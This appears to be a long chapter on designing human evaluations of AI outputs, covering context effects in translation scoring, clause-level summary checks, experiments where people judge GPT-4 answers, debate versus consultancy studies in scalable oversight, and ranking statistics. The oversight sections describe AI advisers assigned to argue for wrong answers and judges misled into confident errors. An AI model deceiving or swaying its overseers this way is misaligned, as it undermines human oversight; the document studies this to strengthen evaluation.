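*Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) describes earlier work on English subtitles translated into Russian, in which 7% of pairs of neighbouring sentences were acceptable separately but wrong together. Context matters at least this often in those subtitles, because some errors would only have appeared with more than two sentences.

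In a study by Sheila Castilho, evaluators agreed most when they scored single sentences in random order, less when they scored sentences within a document, and least when they gave whole documents a single score. Hiding context can raise agreement while lowering accuracy, because evaluators who can't see a mistake will agree that it isn't there.

Knowles and Lo's analysis shows that bad sentences can also lower the scores of the sentences that follow them. In the 2022 WMT campaign, evaluators scored the sentences of a document in order, from 0 to 100. To check that evaluators were paying attention, the organisers repeated some documents after corrupting a few sentences with random words. The other sentences stayed the same, so evaluators scored them twice. On average, sentences before the first corrupted one scored 0.26 points higher the second time, while sentences after it scored 1.9 points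 lower.

The average effect was small, and the most common difference between the two scores was zero. The effect was absent for English to Japanese and in the 2021 data. Evaluators usually scored the corrupted sentences near zero, so an ordinary mistake would probably have less influence on neighbouring sentences.

This effect is the opposite of the one seen when competing translations were shown side by side, where stronger neighbours slightly lowered a translation's score. Evaluators may contrast rival translations but treat sentences from one translation as evidence about the same system. Knowles and Lo consider two explanations. The sentence may fit less well with its damaged surroundings, which would make the score a fair judgement of the document, or the damage may make evaluators harsher, which would be a bias.

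Showing documents also makes it harder to divide the work among evaluators in a way that is fair to every system. An evaluator who judges ten sentences in a row from one system will cover fewer systems in a session than one who judges single sentences. Evaluators also use the scale differently, so a system assigned to a lenient one would benefit. When the English-to-Japanese evaluators all scored the same set, one never gave a score below 52, while most gave some scores below 25. Researchers can estimate and adjust for such differences if everyone scores a common set first, as WMT had evaluators do in 2022 for some language pairs.

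*Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025) argues that context has only a limited effect on overall scores. Two professional translators rated English-to-Korean translations on nine features that depend on the wider text, such as style and consistent reference, and gave sentence-level and overall scores. The nine features explained 11% of the variation in overall scores. Adding the sentence-level score raised this to 54%.

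The 11% probably understates the importance of context. The translators could read the whole document when they scored each sentence, so those scores may already include errors that only context revealed. Rare errors also explain little of the variation in scores, even when they are serious. If a serious error appears in 7% of texts and lowers their scores by 20 points, it adds 0.07 × 0.93 × 20², or about 26, to the variance. With an overall standard deviation of 20 points, that is 6.5% of the total variance.

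### Judging a summary clause by clause

Context adds material around the part being judged, but evaluators can also judge smaller parts while the amount of material stays the same. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) studied this with summaries of about 200 words. It found that among 44 papers in which people had evaluated summaries from long-form datasets, 37 had asked for a judgement of the whole summary.

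Krishna and colleagues compared rating whole summaries with judging them clause by clause, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and medical articles. For the whole-summary ratings, three people each rated how faithful a summary was to its source. For the clause-by-clause judgements, three people each decided whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation of evaluators' scores on a 100-point scale, where lower values mean closer agreement.

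| Summaries | Judged whole | Judged clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Medical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Medical articles, with less copied text | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If an evaluator's departures from the usual judgement have a standard deviation of σ on each clause and are independent, their effect on the average of n clauses is

σ / √n

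If someone departs from the usual judgement on a random 10% of clauses, the standard deviation for a single clause is 0.3. Averaged over 20 clauses, it falls to 0.067, or 6.7 points out of 100, which is close to the result for stories. The gain is real, but it can occur even if people judge a clause no more accurately than they would judge a summary.

The story summaries also had different evaluators and scales in the two arrangements. Clause-level scores gave more precise estimates of how well automatic measures match human judgement. This is a better sign of progress because the estimates were correlations, so a narrower range of scores can't account for the added precision. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

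Whether evaluators rate a whole summary or judge each clause separately matters more when a single error is serious. Suppose a medical article reports that a treatment did not reduce infections in patients over 65, and a 20-clause summary omits "not" in clause 14. The summary is otherwise fluent and on topic. To notice the mistake, an evaluator rating the whole summary has to remember one result from an article of about 3,000 words. If evaluators judge clause 14 separately, they have to ask whether the article supports it, and will probably look for the result.

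A summary with 19 correct clauses and one that reverses a result would still score 95%. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight, though they acknowledge that some clauses may matter more than others. A reader who sees only the average score could therefore miss a reversed result that the evaluators had found.

Later evaluations have also used small units. According to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), the leading method for evaluating machine translation is the kind of error marking that Song and colleagues used. The method's severity ratings partly solve the problem of equal weights. The paper explores whether evaluators can improve these marks by working with each other or with a machine.

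### Judging part of a summary

In a related experiment by Krishna and colleagues, evaluators took a median of about 41 seconds to judge each clause, so 20 clauses would take roughly 14 minutes. Evaluators could save time by judging a random selection of clauses. When Krishna and colleagues used only half the judgements, the ranking of summaries correlated with the ranking from all the judgements (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89). Some of that agreement was guaranteed because the full set included the half.

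The standard deviation between evaluators rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% increase that the averaging formula, σ/√n, predicts when n is halved. Evaluators given 30% or fewer of the clauses in medical summaries agreed less than those who rated whole summaries.

The greater danger is that nobody will judge the clause with the error. If a summary has n clauses of which e are wrong, and an evaluator judges m at random, the probability of missing every error is

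C(n − e, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m clauses from n. With 20 clauses and 10 judged, one error escapes 50% of the time, two errors both escape 24% of the time, and three all escape 11% of the time. Krishna and colleagues weren't worried about this because the systems they tested made many errors. A better system makes fewer, so partial judgement becomes riskier as systems improve. It still works for comparing average quality across many summaries, but not for approving one medical summary. Giving three evaluators different random halves reduces the chance that nobody sees a particular clause to 12.5%, although sometimes only one of them will see it.

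### Highlighted source passages

Highlighting the parts of the source that relate to each clause might recover the lost time. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 50 clauses in which they had inserted an error and 50 they had left unchanged. The highlights came from either software or the researchers.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Seconds per clause | Seconds per clause, first five |
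|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights saved time only on the first few clauses. After that, evaluators knew the source well enough to find passages themselves. Accuracy was already 93% without highlights, so they could improve it only a little. Quoted evidence did help the less practised fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, who would otherwise have had to find a source on the web for each sentence.

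When Krishna and colleagues asked five evaluators about their experience, most said that the highlights alone were not enough to make a judgement. Even relevant passages could leave out who a pronoun referred to. The software's highlights were least useful when a clause was wrong, because there may be no passage to highlight for an invented claim. An evaluator has to search the rest of the document before marking such a clause as unsupported. Small units therefore give evaluators less to decide at once without reducing how much they need to read.

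## Experiments that add opposing arguments or research time

An evaluator who doubts an AI's answer can research the question or read arguments for and against the answer. Either could reveal a mistake that the answer's own explanation hides. Much of the research on these methods belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems with more knowledge of a task than they have.

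### Twenty minutes of research

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested what research adds once people have seen an AI's answer. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each judged 48 difficult questions over several weeks. Every question had two options. There were 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had three stages:

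1. The participant estimated the probability that each option was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the estimate.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

The researchers also gave half the participants, chosen at random, research guidance in the form of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the particular answer they were judging. One item asked for a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and its guidance began by suggesting that participants look up the exact meaning of "klaku".

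Participants were right 73% of the time with guidance and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer would have done about as well without any research, which would take 16 hours at twenty minutes for each of the 48 questions. Because participants' accuracy stayed close to 75%, they must have rejected about as many of GPT-4's right answers as wrong ones.

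### Confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log-odds. If p is the probability that someone gives to an option, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. The participants without guidance finished with average log-odds of 1.31 for the correct option, which is odds of about 3.7 to 1, or a probability of 79%. The guidance group finished at 1.15, which was not significantly different.

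On this scale, the same change in probability counts for more near certainty. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, but moving from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. A few very confident answers can therefore have a large effect on the average, and the 79% is not the average of the probabilities people gave.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, whether the answer was right or wrong. From the first estimate to the last, the log-odds for the correct option rose by an average of 1.17 without guidance, and people moved 0.72 further towards GPT-4's right answers than towards its wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that people moved about 2.0 towards right answers and 1.3 towards wrong ones. A person who began undecided would have ended up 88% sure of a right answer and 78% sure of a wrong one.

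The average rise of 1.17 makes the process look more successful than it was. If someone added one unit of log-odds to GPT-4's answer on every question, whether it was right or wrong, the average for the correct option would still rise by 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, because GPT-4 is usually right. Only the 0.72 difference is evidence that people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and some of that may have come from reading GPT-4's reasoning or from what they already knew.

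### Whether seeing the answer caused the problem

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports an existing belief. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Several became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

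Finding no contradiction may be only very weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a non-expert finds no contradiction 95% of the time when an answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, finding no contradiction should raise confidence in its answer from 75% to only 78%. A lawyer would be more likely to notice a contradiction, so it should be stronger evidence when a lawyer finds none.

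However, people can become more confident in a wrong answer without any confirmation bias. Ordinary web pages may also support the wrong option on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so people who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have made the same mistakes. To separate these explanations, the experiment needed a randomly assigned group that researched the questions without the AI's answer.

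The extended version of *Confirmation bias* includes ten people who worked without GPT-4's answers, but the researchers recruited them separately. They averaged 73% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 82%, so GPT-4's answers could have helped or harmed accuracy considerably. Overall accuracy also can't show whether these ten people became more confident in the wrong option on the questions GPT-4 missed.

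The spread of scores is more informative. Two of the ten people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Among people who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance, the standard deviation was 4 points, compared with about 6 if each person had an independent 75% chance of being right on each of 48 questions. The smaller spread suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if they were following the same source.

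### The quality of the guidance

Subject experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They thought only 28 of the 72 suggested research questions (39%) were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. The share was 55% among the research questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. It varied by subject, from 4 of 18 for Lojban to 10 of 18 for surgery. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the guidance, so a gap in its knowledge could have affected both.

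The guidance made people less confident in right answers but not in wrong ones, which is the opposite of its purpose. But the guidance tested was mediocre, and suggestions written by the experts might have worked better.

The 67 people in the first wave scored slightly lower with guidance (72%) than without it (74%, p = 0.027). In the second wave of 39 people, those with guidance scored 75% and those without it 74%. By then, Recchia and colleagues had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, let participants stop their research early, and changed other instructions. The second wave was also smaller, so it is unclear whether any of these changes caused the different result. Even with the bonus, people became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

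### Arguments for both options

Before the main study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each on the same subjects. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an older model, but could not consult anything else. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

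| Measure | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Movement towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Participants had been right 55% of the time before the conversation, so talking to the model helped. But those who only had the conversation were significantly less accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. The group that read both arguments had a four-point advantage, but it was not significant. This group was more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

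The two arguments seem to have made people less willing to defer to the model, which explains their worse Brier scores. The model was usually right, so being less confident in it worsened their scores on most questions. If the model had been wrong half the time, the same caution might have improved their scores.

Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had missed, and about 82% of the others. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one beforehand. In another 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 included cases where the person learned nothing useful and cases where they apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. So people's own questioning accounts for only part of their success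 on the questions the model had missed.

### Longer conversations and wrong answers

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), had a more encouraging result. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant answered questions substantially better than either the assistant alone or unaided people. The questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had too little time to read in full.

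Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. A replication with a stronger model found a larger gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8. Neither dataset showed a significant difference on QuALITY.

They suggest that people on MMLU may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This could produce a large improvement without any ability to detect the model's errors. For example, suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they will score 55%. If they instead accept the answers of a model that is right on 65% of the questions they don't know, they will score

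0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%

The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, and someone using this strategy would then provide no useful check on the model.

Conversation length is weak evidence for this explanation, because difficult questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose people send two messages about each of 100 easy questions and get 90 right, and send six about each of 100 hard questions and get 60 right. Their right answers will follow an average of 3.6 messages and their wrong answers 5.2, even if the extra messages don't affect accuracy. The same pattern could appear if the extra messages helped, as long as people still got more of the hard questions wrong. People who examined the model's claims carefully would also take longer and make more mistakes on hard questions.

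Difficulty may not have had this effect on QuALITY because people who haven't read a story can't easily tell which questions about it are hard. Participants would seldom have known the answers themselves, so the improvement on QuALITY also needs another explanation. Randomly assigning people a limit of two or ten messages would show whether longer conversations help or harm.

### Debates about a story the judge can read

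In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for different answers, usually with a chance to respond to each other, and a judge decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would give the honest side an advantage. Early experiments used questions about stories because researchers could control how much of the text the judge saw.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Everyone could look at the story, and in some conditions they also saw short quotations supporting each answer, either alone or with an argument for each answer. Professional writers chose the quotations and wrote the arguments, without responding to each other.

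About half the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' criteria for a good distractor. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. As in the fact-checking experiments, selected evidence improved accuracy, but adding an argument to it did not.

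The workers may not have read the arguments closely. They typically took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them, although each argument could be up to 500 characters long. About a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them. Workers were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, even though arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length.

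In a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), each side could respond to the other. The judges were the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

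Judges could also abstain. When the scoring rule rewarded a choice only if they were at least 60% sure, arguments made them confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. This harm largely disappeared at a 75% threshold, where judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one with counter-arguments, the same as without any arguments.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

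Debate did better in an experiment where judges depended on the debaters for information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar stories, but its judges saw only short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Software verified that each quotation came from the story. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. The judge could question them and decide when to end the debate. Before the debate, judges usually gave each answer a probability close to 50%.

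The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one of two answers. The expert's answer was chosen at random, so the expert argued for the wrong one half the time. The judge knew both possible answers and could question the expert. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

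This may be because an opponent in a debate can quote the passage that the other side leaves out. In 52% of the errors with a human adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But a debater has to find the passage first, and in 46% of the errors in debates between people, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

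The researchers introduced the adviser condition in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so judges may have had different amounts of practice in the two conditions, which could have affected the comparison. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between debate and an adviser.

Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges were wrong less often with AI debaters (12% of debates) than with an AI adviser (22% of sessions), across 953 judgements. Most errors in debates came from poor arguments by the honest side, especially badly chosen quotations. Errors with an adviser most often came from the judge failing to get the key evidence from it. Judges also agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, which lowered their accuracy because these advisers argued for the wrong answer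 half the time.

The table compares these experiments with Recchia and colleagues' preliminary study, which used opposing arguments but no exchange between the two sides.

| Experiment | What judges could consult | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with opposing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn (about half the questions) | Story for 90 seconds, and quotations | The same material without arguments | 73.3% | 71.7% |
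| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story for five minutes, and quotations | The same material without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | Adviser, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations chosen by the debaters | Adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 88% |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary study | Conversation with the model | Conversation alone, with a model wrong a quarter of the time | 69% | 73% |

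Debate had a clear advantage only where judges couldn't read the source and the alternative was a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Those two conditions occurred together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Both probably matter, because a judge who can search the source has less need of an opponent to reveal a missing passage, and an adviser who so often argues for the wrong answer is a weak alternative.

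### How often the adviser is wrong

An adviser who is wrong half the time is useful for testing whether people can resist a deceptive system. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case for training AI on human ratings. But the results are a poor guide to how well people would do with an ordinary AI that is usually right.

Suppose that an adviser is right on a share q of questions, and that judges are right 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 58% of the time when the adviser is wrong. Their accuracy is then

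90q + 58(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, this gives the 74% that Michael and colleagues observed. The 90% and 58% are hypothetical. In this example, debate accuracy stays at 84% whatever the value of q, because the two debaters always argue for different answers.

| How often the adviser is right | Judge with an adviser | Judge with a debate | Always following the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 84% | 50% |
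| 75% | 82% | 84% | 75% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% | 90% |

Debate's ten-point advantage shrinks to two points when the adviser is right 75% of the time, and judges do better with an adviser than with a debate once the adviser is right more than about 81% of the time. In practice, judges who know an adviser is reliable will probably follow it more often, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

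For this reason, Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing new oversight methods with an adviser that argues for whichever answer it considers right. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with another method than with a leading AI model advising in this way. Their own experiments tested only simple methods, and they say the results reveal little about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds.

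The choice of comparison also determines whether an experiment can isolate the effect of rebuttal. Unlike a single adviser, a debate gives the judge a case for each side and lets each side attack the other's, so an advantage for debate could come from either difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used an automated judge, adds a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate cases for both answers but neither side sees the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from rebuttal. The nearest evidence from human judges is the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which counter-arguments brought no improvement, but those judges could also read the story.

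*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that the way researchers have tested debate doesn't generalise to other oversight methods. It proposes a common measure of whether a method rewards an AI more for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge. This differs from measuring judges' accuracy, because a method could improve accuracy only slightly in one experiment and still encourage honesty if an AI expects its opponent to expose a lie.

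### Debates about contested claims

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debates on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people usually already have opinions. Human judges were 4% to 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and their confidence was better calibrated. This suggests that debate can help even when judges already know something about the subject and no hidden text contains the answer.

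Debate helped most when people's existing beliefs were probably closer to the truth. Judges with mainstream beliefs improved by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges who had initially misjudged claims improved by 4.7%. Even after a debate, judges were right only 70.1% of the time. Because the experiment compared debate with an adviser, it doesn't show whether judges would have done better by spending the same time reading reliable sources.

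## Designing an evaluation

Debate, quotations and extra answers have each helped evaluators in some experiments and not in others, so a designer can't assume that the display that did best in a published experiment will work in a new evaluation. A better approach is to start with the decision the judgements will inform, choose a measure and a display to suit it, and test both before the main evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, also puts objectives near the start of its guide for third-party evaluators.

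### From the decision to the measure

How evaluators should judge an output may depend on the decision their judgement will inform. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models trained on contractors' rankings of outputs. Contractors prioritised helpfulness when labelling training data, but OpenAI told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation because those were what it really cared about.

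Evaluators also need a question they can answer from what they are shown. OpenAI first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate about how people would use the output. It asked instead about content such as violence and insults to protected groups.

These are reasonable starting points for four common decisions:

| Decision | Main measure | What to show first |
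|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems to use | Share of pairs each system wins, with ties | Both outputs |
| How a dozen systems rank | Average scores and ranking stability | Three outputs, each with its own score |
| Whether a system is safe enough | Share of outputs that fail | One output |
| Whether to give evaluators an AI assistant | Accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong | One output without the assistant |

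The designer should also decide how far the result has to generalise. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If an evaluation uses 100 questions to predict how a chatbot will do on next month's questions, those 100 are a sample, and the margin of error has to reflect how much results vary between questions. Hiring more evaluators to judge answers to the same 100 questions won't reduce that part of the error.

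### What evaluators see first

Evaluators can't forget a second answer or an AI verdict once they have seen it. To measure how extra material changes judgements, a designer should therefore use staged disclosure, starting with one output and no assistance. The interface should lock the evaluator's first verdict and confidence before it shows anything else.

OpenAI's contractors scored each output from 1 to 7, marked any problems, and ranked all the outputs for the prompt, roughly in that order. Only the first score for each prompt was made without other outputs to compare against, since a contractor scoring the fourth output had already read three others.

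Recording both verdicts lets the designer report results separately for right and wrong AI information. In this invented example, the AI is right on 150 of 200 judgements:

| AI information | Correct before | Correct after | Mistakes corrected | Correct verdicts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (150) | 105 | 126 | 24 | 3 |
| Wrong (50) | 35 | 25 | 2 | 12 |
| All (200) | 140 | 151 | 26 | 15 |

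With the AI's help, evaluators' overall accuracy rose from 70% to 75.5%, but it fell from 70% to 50% in cases where the AI was wrong. Evaluators over-relied on the AI in those cases, abandoning 12 of their 35 correct verdicts. They under-relied on it where it was right, keeping 21 of their 45 wrong verdicts. Reporting the two kinds of case separately also lets readers estimate results with another assistant. If the AI were right only half the time and evaluators responded in the same way, their accuracy would be 67%, below the 70% they reached without it.

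If evaluators in the main evaluation will see everything from the start, some evaluators in the pilot should too, because committing to a verdict first may change how people treat advice.

### How much information a ranking contains

A ranking of four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, but as with WMT's five-way rankings, these contain less information than six separate choices would, at most 4.6 bits (log₂ 24) instead of six. Noise reduces the useful information further. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its own researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of four-way comparisons.

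If an analyst treats the pairs as independent observations, the results will look too certain. Suppose k systems are equally good and evaluators rank them at random. The number of comparisons that one system wins on a screen is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k − 1, which gives a variance of (k² − 1)/12. With k − 1 independent coin tosses, the variance would be (k − 1)/4. Dividing the true variance by the assumed one gives

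(k + 1) / 3

With four outputs, the true variance of the system's win rate is 1.67 times what the analyst would calculate, so the true standard error is 29% larger. With nine outputs, the standard error is 83% larger. Resampling whole documents, with all the judgements of each document kept together, gives a better estimate of the margin of error. If there are few evaluators, the analysis must also allow for differences between them.

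To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training data that didn't carry over to new data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. The number of training prompts, about 33,000, is a better guide to the amount of independent evidence than the far larger number of pairs.

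The standard statistical model for rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model used for Arena's pairwise votes. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The evaluator picks the best output, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If βᵢ is the strength of the output in place i, the probability of a ranking of k outputs is

P(ranking) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ᵏ [exp(βᵢ) / Σⱼ₌ᵢᵏ exp(βⱼ)]

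Suppose exp(β) is 4 for output A, 2 for B, and 1 each for C and D. The probability of the order A, B, C, D is then

4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 0.125

If all four were equally strong, it would be 1/24, or about 0.042. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs. If the model is true, both methods converge on the right strengths, but fitting whole rankings is more precise with enough data. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, Khetan and Oh (2016) warn that splitting can give wrong estimates even with unlimited data, because it ignores the dependence between pairs. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) limits this warning to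 partial rankings, such as when an evaluator picks a favourite and leaves the rest unordered. For complete rankings, it finds that simple splitting performs about as well.

An analyst who splits rankings of different lengths into pairs should give less weight to each pair from a longer ranking. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) weights each pair by 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of outputs ranked, so the six pairs from four outputs count as two observations and the 36 pairs from nine outputs count as 4.5. Similarly, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), a ranking of k outputs yields k/2 independent comparisons, rounded down. That paper calls this independence doubtful for human evaluators. An evaluator shown two copies of A and two of B would hardly make two independent choices between them.

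Later theory hasn't settled whether learning from whole rankings or from pairs works better in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes work in which longer rankings can in theory make learning more efficient, but splitting them into pairs gave better empirical results. The theory also gives little indication of how many outputs people can rank well. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options, fewer than the nine that some of OpenAI's contractors ranked.

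A more serious weakness of the Plackett-Luce model for evaluation is that it does not account for context effects, such as a decoy that makes one output look better. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that the model is related to Luce's choice axiom, under which the other options present do not affect a choice between two. In the example, A is twice as likely as B to rank first whether or not C and D are present. Designers can check for context effects by comparing how often A beats B when different third outputs are shown.

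### When to judge outputs one at a time

A ranking of outputs, like the experts' rankings of paintings, can't show whether the best one is good enough, because adding the same amount to every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If four chatbots each recommend a dangerous drug dose, the least dangerous answer still ranks first. The scores from OpenAI's reward model had the same problem, and the researchers had to shift them so that answers written by contractors averaged zero.

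Pointwise judgement is better when outputs must meet an absolute standard, especially for safety. It gives each output its own verdict and prevents neighbouring outputs from directly influencing that verdict. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, stronger neighbours lowered scores only slightly, but a slight drop could make a system just above the pass mark fail.

It also gives a failure rate. Suppose evaluators find no failures in n randomly chosen outputs. The largest failure rate p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from

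(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the designer needs 299 outputs without a failure, or 373 if evaluators notice only 80% of failures. If evaluators never notice a particular kind of failure, such as an error that only a second answer would reveal, judging more outputs one at a time won't help. The designer can add a second stage with other outputs or evidence to help find such errors, as long as they keep the first verdicts and report both sets.

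Evaluators who see several outputs at once can still give absolute scores if each score range has a written description. In the Japanese translation experiment, for example, a score of 70 meant that a translation needed light proofreading, however good the others were. This is a sensible compromise for comparing systems, but if the scores will be used to decide whether a system is safe to release, the designer should check them against pointwise judgements.

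### Assigning outputs to screens

Suppose 12 systems have each translated the same documents and evaluators will see three translations at a time. Each document takes four screens with three pairs each, so it covers 12 of the 66 possible pairs of systems. Since 66/12 is 5.5, evaluators need at least six documents to see every pair together. Six is only a lower bound, and this count doesn't prove that a schedule of six exists. The following schedule does it in seven, with the letters A to L standing for the systems:

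| Document | Screen 1 | Screen 2 | Screen 3 | Screen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A E I | B H K | C F L | D G J |
| 2 | A H L | B E J | C G I | D F K |
| 3 | A F J | B G L | C E K | D H I |
| 4 | A G K | B F I | C H J | D E L |
| 5 | B C D | F G H | J K L | A E I |
| 6 | A C D | E G H | I K L | B F J |
| 7 | A B D | E F H | I J L | C G K |

The first four documents cover every pair of systems from different groups (A–D, E–H and I–L), and the last three cover the pairs within each group. One comparison per pair is far too few to show which system is better, so a real evaluation would repeat the schedule with new documents. The designer should randomly reassign the letters to systems for each repeat, and shuffle the order of documents, screens and columns separately for each evaluator.

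Random assignment is simpler and works well with many documents. For each document, any two systems have a 2/11 chance of sharing a screen. After six documents, about 20 of the 66 pairs, on average, will not have appeared together. After 38 documents, the number in the Japanese translation experiment, each pair will have appeared together about seven times on average, and probably every pair will have done so at least once.

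Hidden duplicates also reduce the number of systems shown, so 12 translations that include two duplicates cover only ten systems. A duplicate should appear on a different screen from the original, preferably much later.

### Hours and costs

The same experiment gives a realistic basis for budgeting evaluators' time. It had 97 segments with 12 translations each, including duplicates, which makes 1,164 items. Translators took 77.8 seconds per item with one translation on a screen and 53.7 seconds with three, so judging every item once would take about 25 hours at one per screen and 17 hours at three. Having a second evaluator judge everything would double both figures. In the 25 hours needed at one per screen, evaluators could instead judge about 1,686 items at three per screen, or 45% more.

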